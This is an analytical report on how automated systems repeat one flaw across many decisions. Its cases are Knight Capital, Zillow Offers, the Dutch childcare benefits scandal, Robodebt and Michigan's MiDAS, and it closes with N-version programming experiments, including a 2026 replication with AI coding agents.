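The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and the rule took full effect by the end of November 2011, eight months before Knight's failure. Brokers with direct access to exchanges must have automated controls that block orders once a customer, or the firm as a whole, passes a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that have mistaken prices or sizes or look like duplicates. A broker must keep a written description of these controls and review them at least once a year,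 and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Knight's compliance department listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that Knight met the rule. It did not ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying.

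Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk mistakenly kept using data from a weekend disaster test after the market opened on Monday. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not check whether other systems could send bad orders for other reasons. The code behind the 2011 and 2012 faults was unrelated, but in both cases software traded in error and no general control stopped it in time.

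Knight paid $12 million to settle, less than 3% of what it had already lost from the failure. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

A later error in London shows how limits with gaps can greatly reduce the damage without preventing it. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the bank in 2024, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order and let the remaining $189 billion through to an algorithm that would sell it in portions during the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. That is about 0.3% of the mistaken order, but 24 times what the trader intended. The bank had no hard block that would have rejected the whole order, and the trader could dismiss a warning without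 reading all of it. The outcome also depended on the algorithm trading slowly enough for a person to intervene, which Knight's router did not.

### Thousands of homes, one forecast

Zillow's failure took months rather than minutes, and it did not come from an ordinary software fault. Zillow, which runs the largest US property website, began buying homes in 2018 under the name Zillow Offers. It made cash offers to owners, renovated the homes and resold them. To make a sensible offer, it had to estimate what the home was worth that day and what similar homes would sell for once the work was finished. An error in forecasting the market affects every house bought in the same period, whereas an error in valuing one house affects only that house.

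Zillow publishes an automatic valuation, the Zestimate, for most US homes. In its *Form 10-K* for 2021, it put the median error at 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for homes that were not. If Zillow's purchase prices had a median error of 7.26%, and the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, they would have averaged out to about 0.1% of the price, or under $500 a home, over the 8,353 homes Zillow sold in the last quarter of 2021. Zillow (2022) told its shareholders that it actually lost an average of $24,738 a home, or 6.19%.

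The average loss of $24,738 was smaller than the Zestimate's typical error on an unlisted home, though the comparison is loose because the loss includes renovation, holding and selling costs, and Zillow did not simply offer the Zestimate. No single purchase had to look like a serious mistake. Fortune (2022) described one home that Zillow bought for $350,000, relisted at $366,000 and sold three months later for $329,000, a loss of 6% before costs. A median error doesn't show whether thousands of estimates will be too high at the same time.

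Buying homes also introduced a selection bias that the refund example lacks. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low, so the homes a company buys are disproportionately those it overvalued, even if its errors are independent and average zero across all its offers.

### Losses that appeared only on resale

Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021, according to Michigan Public (2021). Meanwhile the market was cooling. Fortune (2021) reported that sales of homes priced below $250,000 were flat year over year in May but down 23% by September.

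Zillow's accounts showed little sign of trouble until the third quarter of 2021. Its home-buying and selling business made a gross profit of about $60 million in the first quarter and $70 million in the second, then a gross loss of $237 million in the third. That loss included a write-down of about $304 million on unsold homes that Zillow had bought for more than it now expected to get for them (Zillow, 2021). Without the write-down, the business would have made a gross profit of about $67 million on the homes it had sold, similar to the previous two quarters.

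Banks face the same delay when they learn of a fraud only after a customer complains. The wait is longer with houses, and a backlog of renovations lengthened Zillow's further. Its sales in the summer of 2021 mainly reflected decisions it had made in the spring.

On 18 October Zillow announced that it would stop signing new purchases until the end of the year, and on 2 November that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Knight's position had stopped growing when its automated decisions stopped, but Zillow had to keep buying homes for weeks to honour contracts it had already signed. It sold 8,353 homes in the final quarter but held about 10,000 at both the start and the end, so it must have bought more than 8,000 others.

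Resale prices were then better than Zillow had expected. Write-downs over the two quarters came to $405 million, $160 million below the midpoint of its forecast range. The home-buying segment lost $881 million before tax in 2021, which also includes interest, running costs and the cost of closing.

### The model or the managers

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices", which he said "far exceeds what we anticipated". The company had found it too hard to predict prices more than six months ahead, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. Only two weeks earlier, Zillow had attributed its pause in buying to shortages of labour and supplies.

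Shareholders who sued the company gave a different account, which the trial judge summarised in an order that Zillow (2026) reproduced in a filing to the US Supreme Court. They alleged that Zillow had fallen behind its competitors and launched "Project Ketchup" to buy homes faster. Purchasing managers added "overlays" of up to 7% to the algorithm's prices, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow also cut contractors' pay, and many contractors then turned its work down, which caused the backlog. In public, the shareholders said, Zillow credited the growth to better pricing models and strong demand.

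The same lawsuit contains evidence that the algorithm also erred, but in the opposite direction. Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* reports that Zillow missed its purchase targets in June 2021 because its algorithms underestimated how fast prices were rising. On this account, managers raised the offers to correct an overly cautious model shortly before the market slowed.

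No court has decided between these versions. The judge who let the case proceed found statements about the algorithms potentially misleading because people were allegedly adjusting the prices (Shearman, *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action*), but judges assume the allegations are true at that stage. In October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing, subject to a judge's approval (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). Insurance will cover about $48 million of that.

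It is hard to doubt that the overlays existed. On appeal, Zillow argued that it had not revealed them until 9 and 17 November 2021, too late to match the statements in dispute, which presupposes that they existed. Their effect is less certain. The maximum overlay of 7% would add $28,000 to the offer on a $400,000 home, slightly more than the average loss per home at the end of 2021. If Zillow had added the maximum to every offer, the overlays alone could explain the losses. But the judge's summary doesn't give the average overlay, and if it was smaller, the forecast would account for more of the loss.

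Opendoor, Zillow's main rival, kept buying homes and a year later wrote down $573 million in one quarter. *One Year Later* (2022) calculates that Opendoor's write-down per home in stock was nearly identical to Zillow's. A different company with its own pricing made much the same mistake when the market turned, so Project Ketchup can't be the whole explanation for losses of this kind. But Opendoor's loss came a year after Zillow's, which suggests that Zillow's own choices help explain why it lost money so early. *One Year Later* also estimates that Zillow probably avoided at least a billion dollars of further losses by closing its home-buying business when it did.

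The dispute matters less for correlated errors than it did for the lawsuit, because a forecast built into the model and an instruction to add 7% are both single choices that raise thousands of offers together. It does matter for prevention, because testing the model would not have caught the overlays. If the shareholders are right, putting a person in charge of the price would not have helped either, since people in that position applied the overlays.

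Information about the problem was also available to Zillow before it stopped. *Heavy-hitters back Zillow’s SCOTUS petition in securities case* (Real Estate News, 2026) reports the company's defence that press and analysts had quantified its forecasting difficulties seven times before the share price fell. On 31 October 2021, analysts at the investment bank KeyBanc reported that Zillow was listing many homes for less than it had paid. Outsiders could work that out from public listings, and Zillow had the same data and more.

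### Whether a coding fault says anything about AI

Power Peg was a fixed piece of code with a missing counter, very unlike an AI model, so a reader could accept everything about Knight and conclude only that firms should delete old code. jrvarma.in's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a blog post from the week of the SEC's order, comes close to this view. It calls the failure to retest Power Peg in 2005 the biggest mistake and the missed server perhaps the least serious. It also argues that much of the SEC's list of missing controls does not hold up, because code called only by other code does not normally repeat the caller's checks, just as a bank's software doesn't ask for the customer's password at every step.

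The comparison with passwords leaves out what the router did. Other programs had checked the customers' orders, which were fine. The mistake arose inside the router as it turned one order into thousands, so only a check on its output could have caught it. Such a check would have worked just as well against a mistyped number, a corrupted file or a bad prediction, because it doesn't depend on why the output is wrong.

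Better testing would have removed this defect but would not have reduced how much Knight could lose from the next one, as the test-data error of 2011 had already shown. The loss was so large because Knight's software made about 1,500 trades a second for 45 minutes with nothing to stop it, and the same conditions can arise with any kind of software.

Two differences limit how far Knight's case applies to AI models. Knight's faulty server made the same mistake on every order it handled, whereas a model may go wrong on only some inputs, or give different answers to the same question. A model's errors could therefore be much less correlated than Knight's, though how much less has to be measured. Knight's errors were also obviously absurd, since no customer had ordered nearly that many shares. A model's errors are more likely to look reasonable, as Zillow's offers did, and a limit designed to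 catch absurd orders would miss them.

Zillow is the closer precedent in that respect. It had switched its valuation model to a neural network in 2021, each of the model's errors looked plausible on its own, and it took months for evidence of them to appear. A cap could still have helped if it had limited how many homes Zillow owned at once rather than the price of each one.

Knight's case is also narrow because the flaw stayed on one firm's servers, whereas the faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 disabled computers at many organisations. Other traders got better or worse prices that morning because of Knight, but the firm bore the main loss and soon had to sell itself.

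### Cases known because they were disasters

Knight and Zillow are famous because they lost hundreds of millions of dollars, while a firm whose limit stopped a runaway program after one second has no reason to announce it. Cases chosen for their large losses therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a shared flaw leads to one.

It also exaggerates the importance of whatever the investigators find. If 600 of 1,000 brokers have no limit linked to their orders, and one of those 600 has a disaster within ten years, the investigators will find that the firm lacked a linked limit. They would find the same thing whether the risk to such firms was one in 600 per decade or fifty times greater. To learn how much the limits matter, someone would have to compare the 600 with the other 400, including all the firms where nothing happened.

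A list of Knight's errors drawn from newspaper headlines would leave out all but one. The defect in Power Peg existed for seven years without costing anything. The $7.5 million loss in 2011 appears in the SEC's order as background to a loss about 60 times as large. The order also briefly mentions, without amounts, that the desk responsible for that loss had made erroneous trades in the months before July 2012.

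Choosing cases by type of business helps a little. Zillow and Opendoor both bought homes at scale based on price forecasts, and both took heavy write-downs within about a year of each other, which is more informative than Zillow's collapse alone. But both companies were exposed to the same national housing market, so together they are still close to a single observation. Brokers could provide much better evidence from records they already keep by reporting how many orders their limits blocked and how large the position would have grown if the limits had failed.

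## Dutch childcare benefits and Australia's Robodebt: one flaw, losses borne by citizens

Government agencies in the Netherlands and Australia each repeated one mistake across many decisions for years, and citizens bore the losses. Knight Capital, which was losing its own money, stopped its fault in 45 minutes. The Dutch tax authority treated tens of thousands of parents as cheats and reclaimed their childcare benefits, often over trivial paperwork errors. Australia's welfare agency demanded money from about 433,000 people after dividing their yearly earnings evenly across fortnights.

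### How the Dutch authority picked files to check

The Dutch state reimburses part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study, from 33.3% for high-income families to 96% for low-income ones. The Benefits division of the tax authority pays in advance, calculates the final entitlement later and reclaims any overpayment.

In 2013 the division began scoring applications and renewals with a risk classification model, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs from official documents. Its developers compared past applications that officials had accepted with ones they had found incorrect. For each new application, the model checked several dozen indicators and added up points for each one that applied. The more an application resembled ones that officials had previously found incorrect, the higher it scored. The model was self-learning, so its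 scoring could change as new cases came in, without a programmer rewriting it.

The score estimated the risk that an application contained mistakes, not that it was fraudulent. The division approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. The official did not learn why the score was high, but could ask the parents for more evidence, stop the benefit or label the application as fraudulent.

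One of the indicators was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Anyone with only foreign nationalities counted as a "no", which, together with other indicators, made selection more likely. The Dutch data protection authority received a tip-off in April 2017 and reported its findings in its decision to fine the finance minister (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The division had added the indicator because of what its inspectors had noticed in earlier checks, and used it from March 2016 to October 2018. The minister conceded that the division had no proper, objective grounds for it. People put the indicator into the model, so the model's ability to learn does not explain the discrimination.

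In August 2021 the Dutch government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. That is hard to reconcile with its response to the data protection authority a year earlier, in which it accepted that non-Dutch applicants had been more likely to face a manual check.

### From a missing signature to a full repayment

The score affected who was examined, and the rules officials then applied determined how much a family lost. The division could reclaim the whole allowance and stop future payments if parents had paid their share of the childcare bill late or incompletely, or if a signature was missing from the contract with the provider.

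If a family's childcare cost €15,000 a year and the state covered 96%, the family received €14,400 and had to pay the other €600 itself. Suppose that family could prove it had paid only €500. If the division had reduced the benefit in proportion to the costs the family could prove, it would have reclaimed 96% of the missing €100, or €96. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it reclaimed the full €14,400, 150 times as much. A high-income family with the same childcare costs would have had to repay about €5,000, so poorer families had to repay more for the same fault.

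Another fixed rule then made the debt harder to pay. If officials had labelled parents as fraudsters, and those parents had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000 in total, the division also recorded, without checking, that they had acted with intent or gross negligence. The family in the example would exceed both limits. Parents recorded this way could not repay in instalments. According to Amnesty International, the division used the €3,000 limit only to get through thousands of requests for payment plans faster. Staff could have applied this rule by hand, and it still repeated the same error as consistently as software would.

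### Suspicion by group

The tax authority came to suspect many parents without using the risk score. In 2013 it set up a team to investigate childminding agencies suspected of helping parents to cheat, and its Benefits division did not examine each family's file before stopping payments to the parents who used those agencies. The parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal in 2020 found that officials assumed about 80% of the parents in such a group were guilty. The National Ombudsman had already criticised the treatment of 232 families in one of these cases in August 2017.

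Even if the 80% figure had been right, a group of 300 families would have included 60 innocent ones, and all 60 would have lost their benefits at the same time because officials made a single decision for the whole group. A faulty program would have had the same effect. If officials had examined each family separately, they would still have made mistakes, but the mistakes would have been scattered.

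Officials also grouped applicants by nationality. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants who had it. At least 97% of them were therefore not part of the alert. The data protection authority found that searches of this kind ran from 2013 to 2019 and ruled them discriminatory.

### How much of this was automated

The timing limits how much of the harm the model can explain. The 232 families in the Ombudsman's report lost their benefits in 2014, about two years before the period for which the data protection authority established that the model used citizenship. The authority's fine covers three practices, of which only the use of citizenship as an indicator involved the model. The others were the nationality searches and the storage of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, says the tax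 authority still held for 1.4 million people in 2018. Yet IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros* quotes the data protection authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, summing up the case as one in which "unlawful processing with an algorithm has violated the right to non-discrimination".

Parliament's inquiries gave the algorithm a much smaller role in the scandal. The 2020 committee report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), criticised legislators for writing a law with no room for individual circumstances, officials for treating parents as groups, and judges for upholding both the law and the repayments. A second inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to People and the Law"), reached similar conclusions in 2024 about Dutch fraud policy as a whole. Amnesty International concentrates on the model but does not really contradict these findings. It calls the model a small,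 though important, aspect of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to discrimination.

The sources disagree about what happened to a family when the model selected it. Amnesty International writes that payments were suspended immediately. According to the fine decision, selection only made it more likely that an official would review the application by hand. If payments stopped on selection, the software was in effect making a decision, and families went without money before anyone had read their file. If selection only put a file on an official's desk, people made every harmful decision, but about files that a biased score had chosen.

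Years later, it was still unclear whether choosing someone for inspection counts as a decision based solely on automated processing, which European data protection law restricts. The data protection authority advised the government on that question in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). In *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (August 2025), it urgently asked the tax authority for a plan to test its selection tools against the rule.

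If the division had chosen files for inspection by lottery, non-Dutch parents would not have faced extra checks, which would have removed a serious injustice. But any parent whose inspected file lacked a signature would still have lost the whole allowance. The model could also have added victims by finding incomplete paperwork more efficiently than a lottery. It learned from files that strict officials had found incorrect, so it would tend to direct later checks towards similar families. Nobody has published an estimate of how large that effect was.

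The government's five criteria for compensating a parent as a victim of "individual bias" also concern what officials did to a family, and none mentions the risk score. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, lists them as stopping the benefit without an individual assessment, demanding too many documents, investigating with zero tolerance, failing to ask for missing information, and cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

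Judges should have been an independent check on those officials, but the Netherlands' highest administrative court, part of the Council of State, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law, and lower courts generally followed it. Each parent who appealed got a separate hearing, but the outcomes depended on the same precedent, so having many judges review the cases did not reduce the error. The highest court abandoned the strict reading in October 2019 and later acknowledged that it had kept it too long.

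### The cost of putting it right

The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state promised every recognised victim at least €30,000. By 31 December 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, with an average award of about €40,400, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). About 61% received no more than the minimum, while 1,864 parents received over €90,000. By then the government had paid just over €1.7 billion of this compensation, according to a Dutch senate document (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

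These awards are a small part of the recovery programme's budget, which is €11.3 billion for 2020 to 2028, or roughly €258,000 for each recognised parent. The programme also pays for debt relief, further damages, schemes for children and former partners, and an organisation that employed the equivalent of 1,889 full-time staff at the end of 2025. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* puts the budget close to €12 billion. The budget may rise further. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim, and members of parliament raised the ruling with the government in Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

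According to *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a timeline by the law firm Holla, the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the nationality data, and in April 2022 it fined the tax authority €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The blacklist held information on at least 244,273 people. The two fines, which the state paid to itself, equal less than 0.1% of the recovery budget.

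The number of recognised victims does not measure the division's errors exactly. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents, nearly half of those recognised, had wrongly received compensation. Assessors had recognised some parents partly because the division could not show that it had written to them before cutting their benefit to zero. In her letter, the responsible state secretary, Sandra Palmen, rejected NRC's account. She wrote that the division's postal records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how parents replied. She argued that most cases have several overlapping causes, which could be separated only by repeating every assessment. She refuses to do this because it would distress parents and cause delay. Some mistakes during the repair also went against parents. About 14,740 recognised victims, a third of the total, failed a quick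 first check and were recognised only after a fuller assessment.

### Robodebt, or a year's income divided by 26

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a clearer case. One formula caused most of the harm, and software applied it with little human involvement.

Australian unemployment benefit depends on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients report during the year. The tax office records the total that each employer paid the person over the year. Centrelink, the welfare payments agency, compared the two and asked recipients to explain any gap, sometimes from many years earlier. If they did not reply or could not produce old payslips, the software spread the tax office's figure evenly over the recorded period of employment, often a whole year. It then recalculated each fortnight's benefit from that average and charged the difference as a debt,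 often with a 10% penalty.

Suppose a casual worker stays on one employer's books all year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the other 13. She claims benefit only while she has no work, reports her income correctly and receives about A$530 a fortnight, the amount she is entitled to. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Under the 2016 income test for a single jobseeker, the first A$104 of fortnightly income did not reduce the benefit, the next A$150 reduced it by 50 cents in the dollar, and anything more reduced it by 60 cents in the dollar. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight therefore cuts the benefit by A$75 + A$447.60 = A$522.60.

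| | Actual income per fortnight | Income after averaging | Correct benefit | Benefit after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None claimed | None claimed |
| 13 fortnights out of work | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$530 | A$7.40 |

She owes nothing, but the software calculates that she was overpaid A$522.60 in each of 13 fortnights, about A$6,800 in total, or nearly A$7,500 with the penalty.

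Averaging a year's income across fortnights gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it fails for people with irregular work. For those who claim benefit during only part of the year, it nearly always overstates what they earned while claiming, because people claim in the fortnights when they earn least. Since nearly all these errors are overestimates, they do not cancel out, however many people the agency assesses.

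Before the scheme, Centrelink staff used the tax data as a lead and followed it up themselves, often by asking employers for payroll records. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. The automated system started about 20,000 a week and left recipients to prove that they did not owe the money. The law required evidence of what a person earned in each fortnight, which an average does not provide, so every debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. The amounts were not all equally wrong, because some recipients had under-reported their income and did owe something.

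In June 2021 the Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had raised at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. That is an average of around A$4,100 for each person pursued and A$2,000 for each person who paid. A debt of that size can ruin someone on unemployment benefit, but it is too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

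A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that lawyers in the social services department had warned in late 2014 that averaging would need a change in the law. It also found that the proposal went to cabinet without that warning. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. Ministers had expected the scheme to save billions, but it cost the government over half a billion Australian dollars more than it saved.

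In 2020 the government settled a class action without admitting liability, agreeing to refund what it had collected and pay a further A$112 million. After the royal commission showed how much officials had known, class members challenged the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The two payments total 78 cents for every dollar it had wrongly collected, on top of the refunds.

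### The same pattern in Michigan

The US state of Michigan had similar trouble with MiDAS, a system that its unemployment insurance agency introduced in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' records with employers' and treated many mismatches as fraud. One of its methods spread a worker's wages for a quarter evenly across the weeks, as Robodebt did with a year's income. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. Claimants then had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. The state reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. Where staff had played some part, the error rate was still about 44%. Michigan stopped the fully automatic findings in the late summer of 2015 and later agreed to a US$20 million settlement.

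### Years instead of minutes

| Flaw | Wrong decisions began | Decisions stopped | Detection time | Who lost money at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's order router | 1 August 2012, 9:30 a.m. | The same morning | 45 minutes | The firm |
| Michigan's automatic fraud findings | October 2013 | Late summer 2015 | Nearly 2 years | Claimants |
| Dutch citizenship indicator | March 2016 at the latest | October 2018 | At least 2½ years | Applicants |
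| Robodebt's income averaging | 2015 | November 2019 | Over 4 years | Recipients |
| Dutch searches by nationality | 2013 | 2019 | About 6 years | Applicants |

Four years is more than 45,000 times as long as 45 minutes. Part of the gap would exist no matter who bore the losses. A stockbroker can value its position every second, whereas a dispute about childcare invoices takes months under any system. Zillow bore its own losses and still needed months, because houses take that long to resell. But such delays don't last six years.

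Suppose the retailer's refund software refused valid claims instead of paying invalid ones. Each error would save the retailer $50. If a bad update caused the software to refuse all 10,000 claims in a day, customers would lose up to $500,000 between them. None of the retailer's records would show that loss, and its accounts would show unusually good results for the day, so a loss limit would not stop the software.

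The agencies were in this position, and their targets made it worse. The Dutch tax authority had to recover enough from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods, so a wrongful repayment counted towards the target as much as a rightful one. Australian ministers had entered Robodebt's expected recoveries in the budget as savings. Both governments treated as income what later turned out to be a liability, so their accounts appeared to improve while each wrong decision increased their exposure.

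Losses in the Dutch Benefits division drew a much faster response when the state bore them than when parents did. In 2013 journalists revealed that gangs had registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The state had lost about €4 million, and within months the tax authority had set up its new anti-fraud team. When the same division made errors at the expense of parents, the losses were far larger and the response took about six years. The comparison is imperfect because fraud by foreigners was also a more popular political cause than the complaints of poor families, and it would be difficult to separate that prejudice from the effect of who was losing money.

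The agencies could learn of the losses only through complaints, which staff handled one at a time. A Robodebt recipient who found old payslips could get the debt reduced or cancelled, but the software kept applying the formula to everyone else. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, decided that debts of this kind had no legal basis. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the ruling helped only the person who had brought the case. When Madeleine Masterton challenged the method in the Federal Court in 2019, Centrelink wiped her debt, which ended the dispute before a judge could rule on averaging. The method finally lost in court in November 2019, when the government conceded Deanna Amato's case.

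Dutch parents had even less information. When they asked which document was missing or which statement was false, the division often did not answer. Without knowing what they had done wrong, they could not easily discover that thousands of others had done the same thing.

No one at the agencies had to keep a total of the errors. In early 2017, Australian officials acknowledged that about a fifth of the people who received a first letter owed nothing, but they presented this as proof that the process worked, since those people had been able to explain the gap. The figure left out everyone who gave up or never opened the letter. In the Netherlands, nobody recorded supposedly unanswered letters as a separate ground for recognising parents as victims, so the ministry still cannot say how many it recognised for that reason.

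A very small audit would have supplied the missing total. If 93% of Michigan's automatic findings were wrong, a reviewer who properly investigated five chosen at random would have had about one chance in 600,000 of finding all five correct. A Robodebt auditor could have drawn 50 debts at random and asked the employers for fortnightly payroll records, as Centrelink's staff used to do. The sample has to include people who did not complain, because the minority who do complain have better records, more confidence or more at stake.

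More information alone would not have been enough, because people inside both governments understood the problem long before it ended. The Australian department's lawyers had given their warning before the scheme began. In the Netherlands, Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser at the Benefits division and now the state secretary running the compensation programme, wrote in March 2017 that the division had treated parents who used one childminding agency wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on her memo. At Knight, everybody who saw the growing position wanted the trading to stop, but officials who wanted to stop the debts had to persuade colleagues for whom stopping meant giving up savings already in the budget.

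Like Knight and Zillow, these cases are known because they were disasters, so they are weak evidence of how long an ordinary error in a benefits system lasts. One wrong Robodebt demand did not cause another, but the total became enormous because in any given month there was almost no chance that anybody would stop the scheme. Limiting the number of debts Centrelink could issue before an outsider checked a sample would have raised that chance, but a trading limit like the one Knight lacked would not.

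## Experiments on whether different programs and models make the same mistakes

Knight Capital, the Dutch tax authority and Centrelink each repeated its own mistake across many decisions. An obvious protection is to have a second program, written by somebody else, check the first, but this works well only if the two go wrong on different cases. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested whether they do, first with programs that people wrote and later with AI models. In nearly every test, the programs or models went wrong on the same cases much more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

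### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, a given pair of versions will both fail on only one input in a million. By the mid-1980s, Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. Some advocates thought voting would make up for less careful programming, and one suggestion was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

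*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) was the first proper test of whether separately written programs fail independently. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program that would read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared every result with that of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

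Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. But the failures coincided far more often than they would have if they were independent, and on some inputs eight programs failed at once. Even if every program had failed on 1% of inputs, a higher rate than any of them had, eight independent programs would fail on the same input only about once in five billion tests.

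As far as anyone knows, the students had not copied from each other. When Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem were hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar. Defenders of N-version programming replied that a better development process could make the programs' errors independent again.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never meet can make correlated errors. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. Pick two programmers at random. On any given input, their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

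average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the value expected if failures are independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, and Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent only in that case.

Suppose a tenth of programmers make mistakes on the same 1% of inputs, and nobody makes mistakes on the rest. The average program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two randomly chosen programs would both fail on an average of one input per million. In this example, they both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or 100 per million.

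By the same reasoning, voting reduces errors only on inputs that fewer than half of programmers get wrong. If 60% get an input wrong, a majority of three will get it wrong about 65% of the time, and adding more voters raises that rate.

The same arithmetic applies when one program checks another's work. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses it for AI models that write software and AI models that look for flaws in it. Suppose the writing model makes a flaw in 10% of cases and the checking model misses 10% of flaws. If these failures are independent, 1% of cases end up with an undetected flaw. But if both models are perfect on the easy 80% of cases and each has an independent 50% chance of failing on the rest, the figure rises to 5%, although each model still fails 10% of the time on average.

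### The same experiment with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The models ran in five agent systems, and each wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests and went on to the million tests that followed.

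On 429 inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 inputs expected if the programs failed independently. Using another programming language made little difference, since the programs in each of the three languages had 419 coincident failures.

Most of the errors came from one geometry calculation. Two of the specification's conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program should check this by finding the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through them has a radius of 13, so a program with this mistake would wrongly report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. The error affects so few inputs that a program containing it passes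 200 random tests about 92% of the time.

Programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different method to compare an angle with its limit. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but give different answers once a rounding tolerance applies. The specification is partly to blame, because it doesn't define which method is right.

### What a vote of three is worth

The 48 programs failed on an average of 387 inputs per million. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and took the majority answer of each group. The average fell to 131 failures per million, and 11,844 groups had none at all. If three programs each failed on 387 inputs per million independently, at least two would fail together on about

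3 × (387 / 1,000,000)² ≈ 0.00000045

of inputs, or 0.45 per million. The real figure is about 290 times higher.

Even the improvement from 387 to 131 overstates the benefit of voting. The published counts exactly fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and two others both fail on 10 more. That pattern gives 429 coincident failures. It also accounts for the 5,452 groups that failed, since 5,406 groups contain at least two of the 18 programs and 46 contain both of the others.

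On this reading, a program chosen at random has a 37.5% chance of containing the shared mistake. The majority of a random group of three has a 31% chance of repeating it, and the majority of a group of five about 27%. Most of the gain from voting came from outvoting one very unreliable program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for 218 of the average of 387 failures per program. Without that program, voting reduces the average only from 173 to 123, because it does little against a mistake that many programs share.

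Every program by OpenAI's Codex agent that passed the opening tests also passed on all of the million inputs. A buyer who could test programs that thoroughly would do better to pick one good program than to let three vote.

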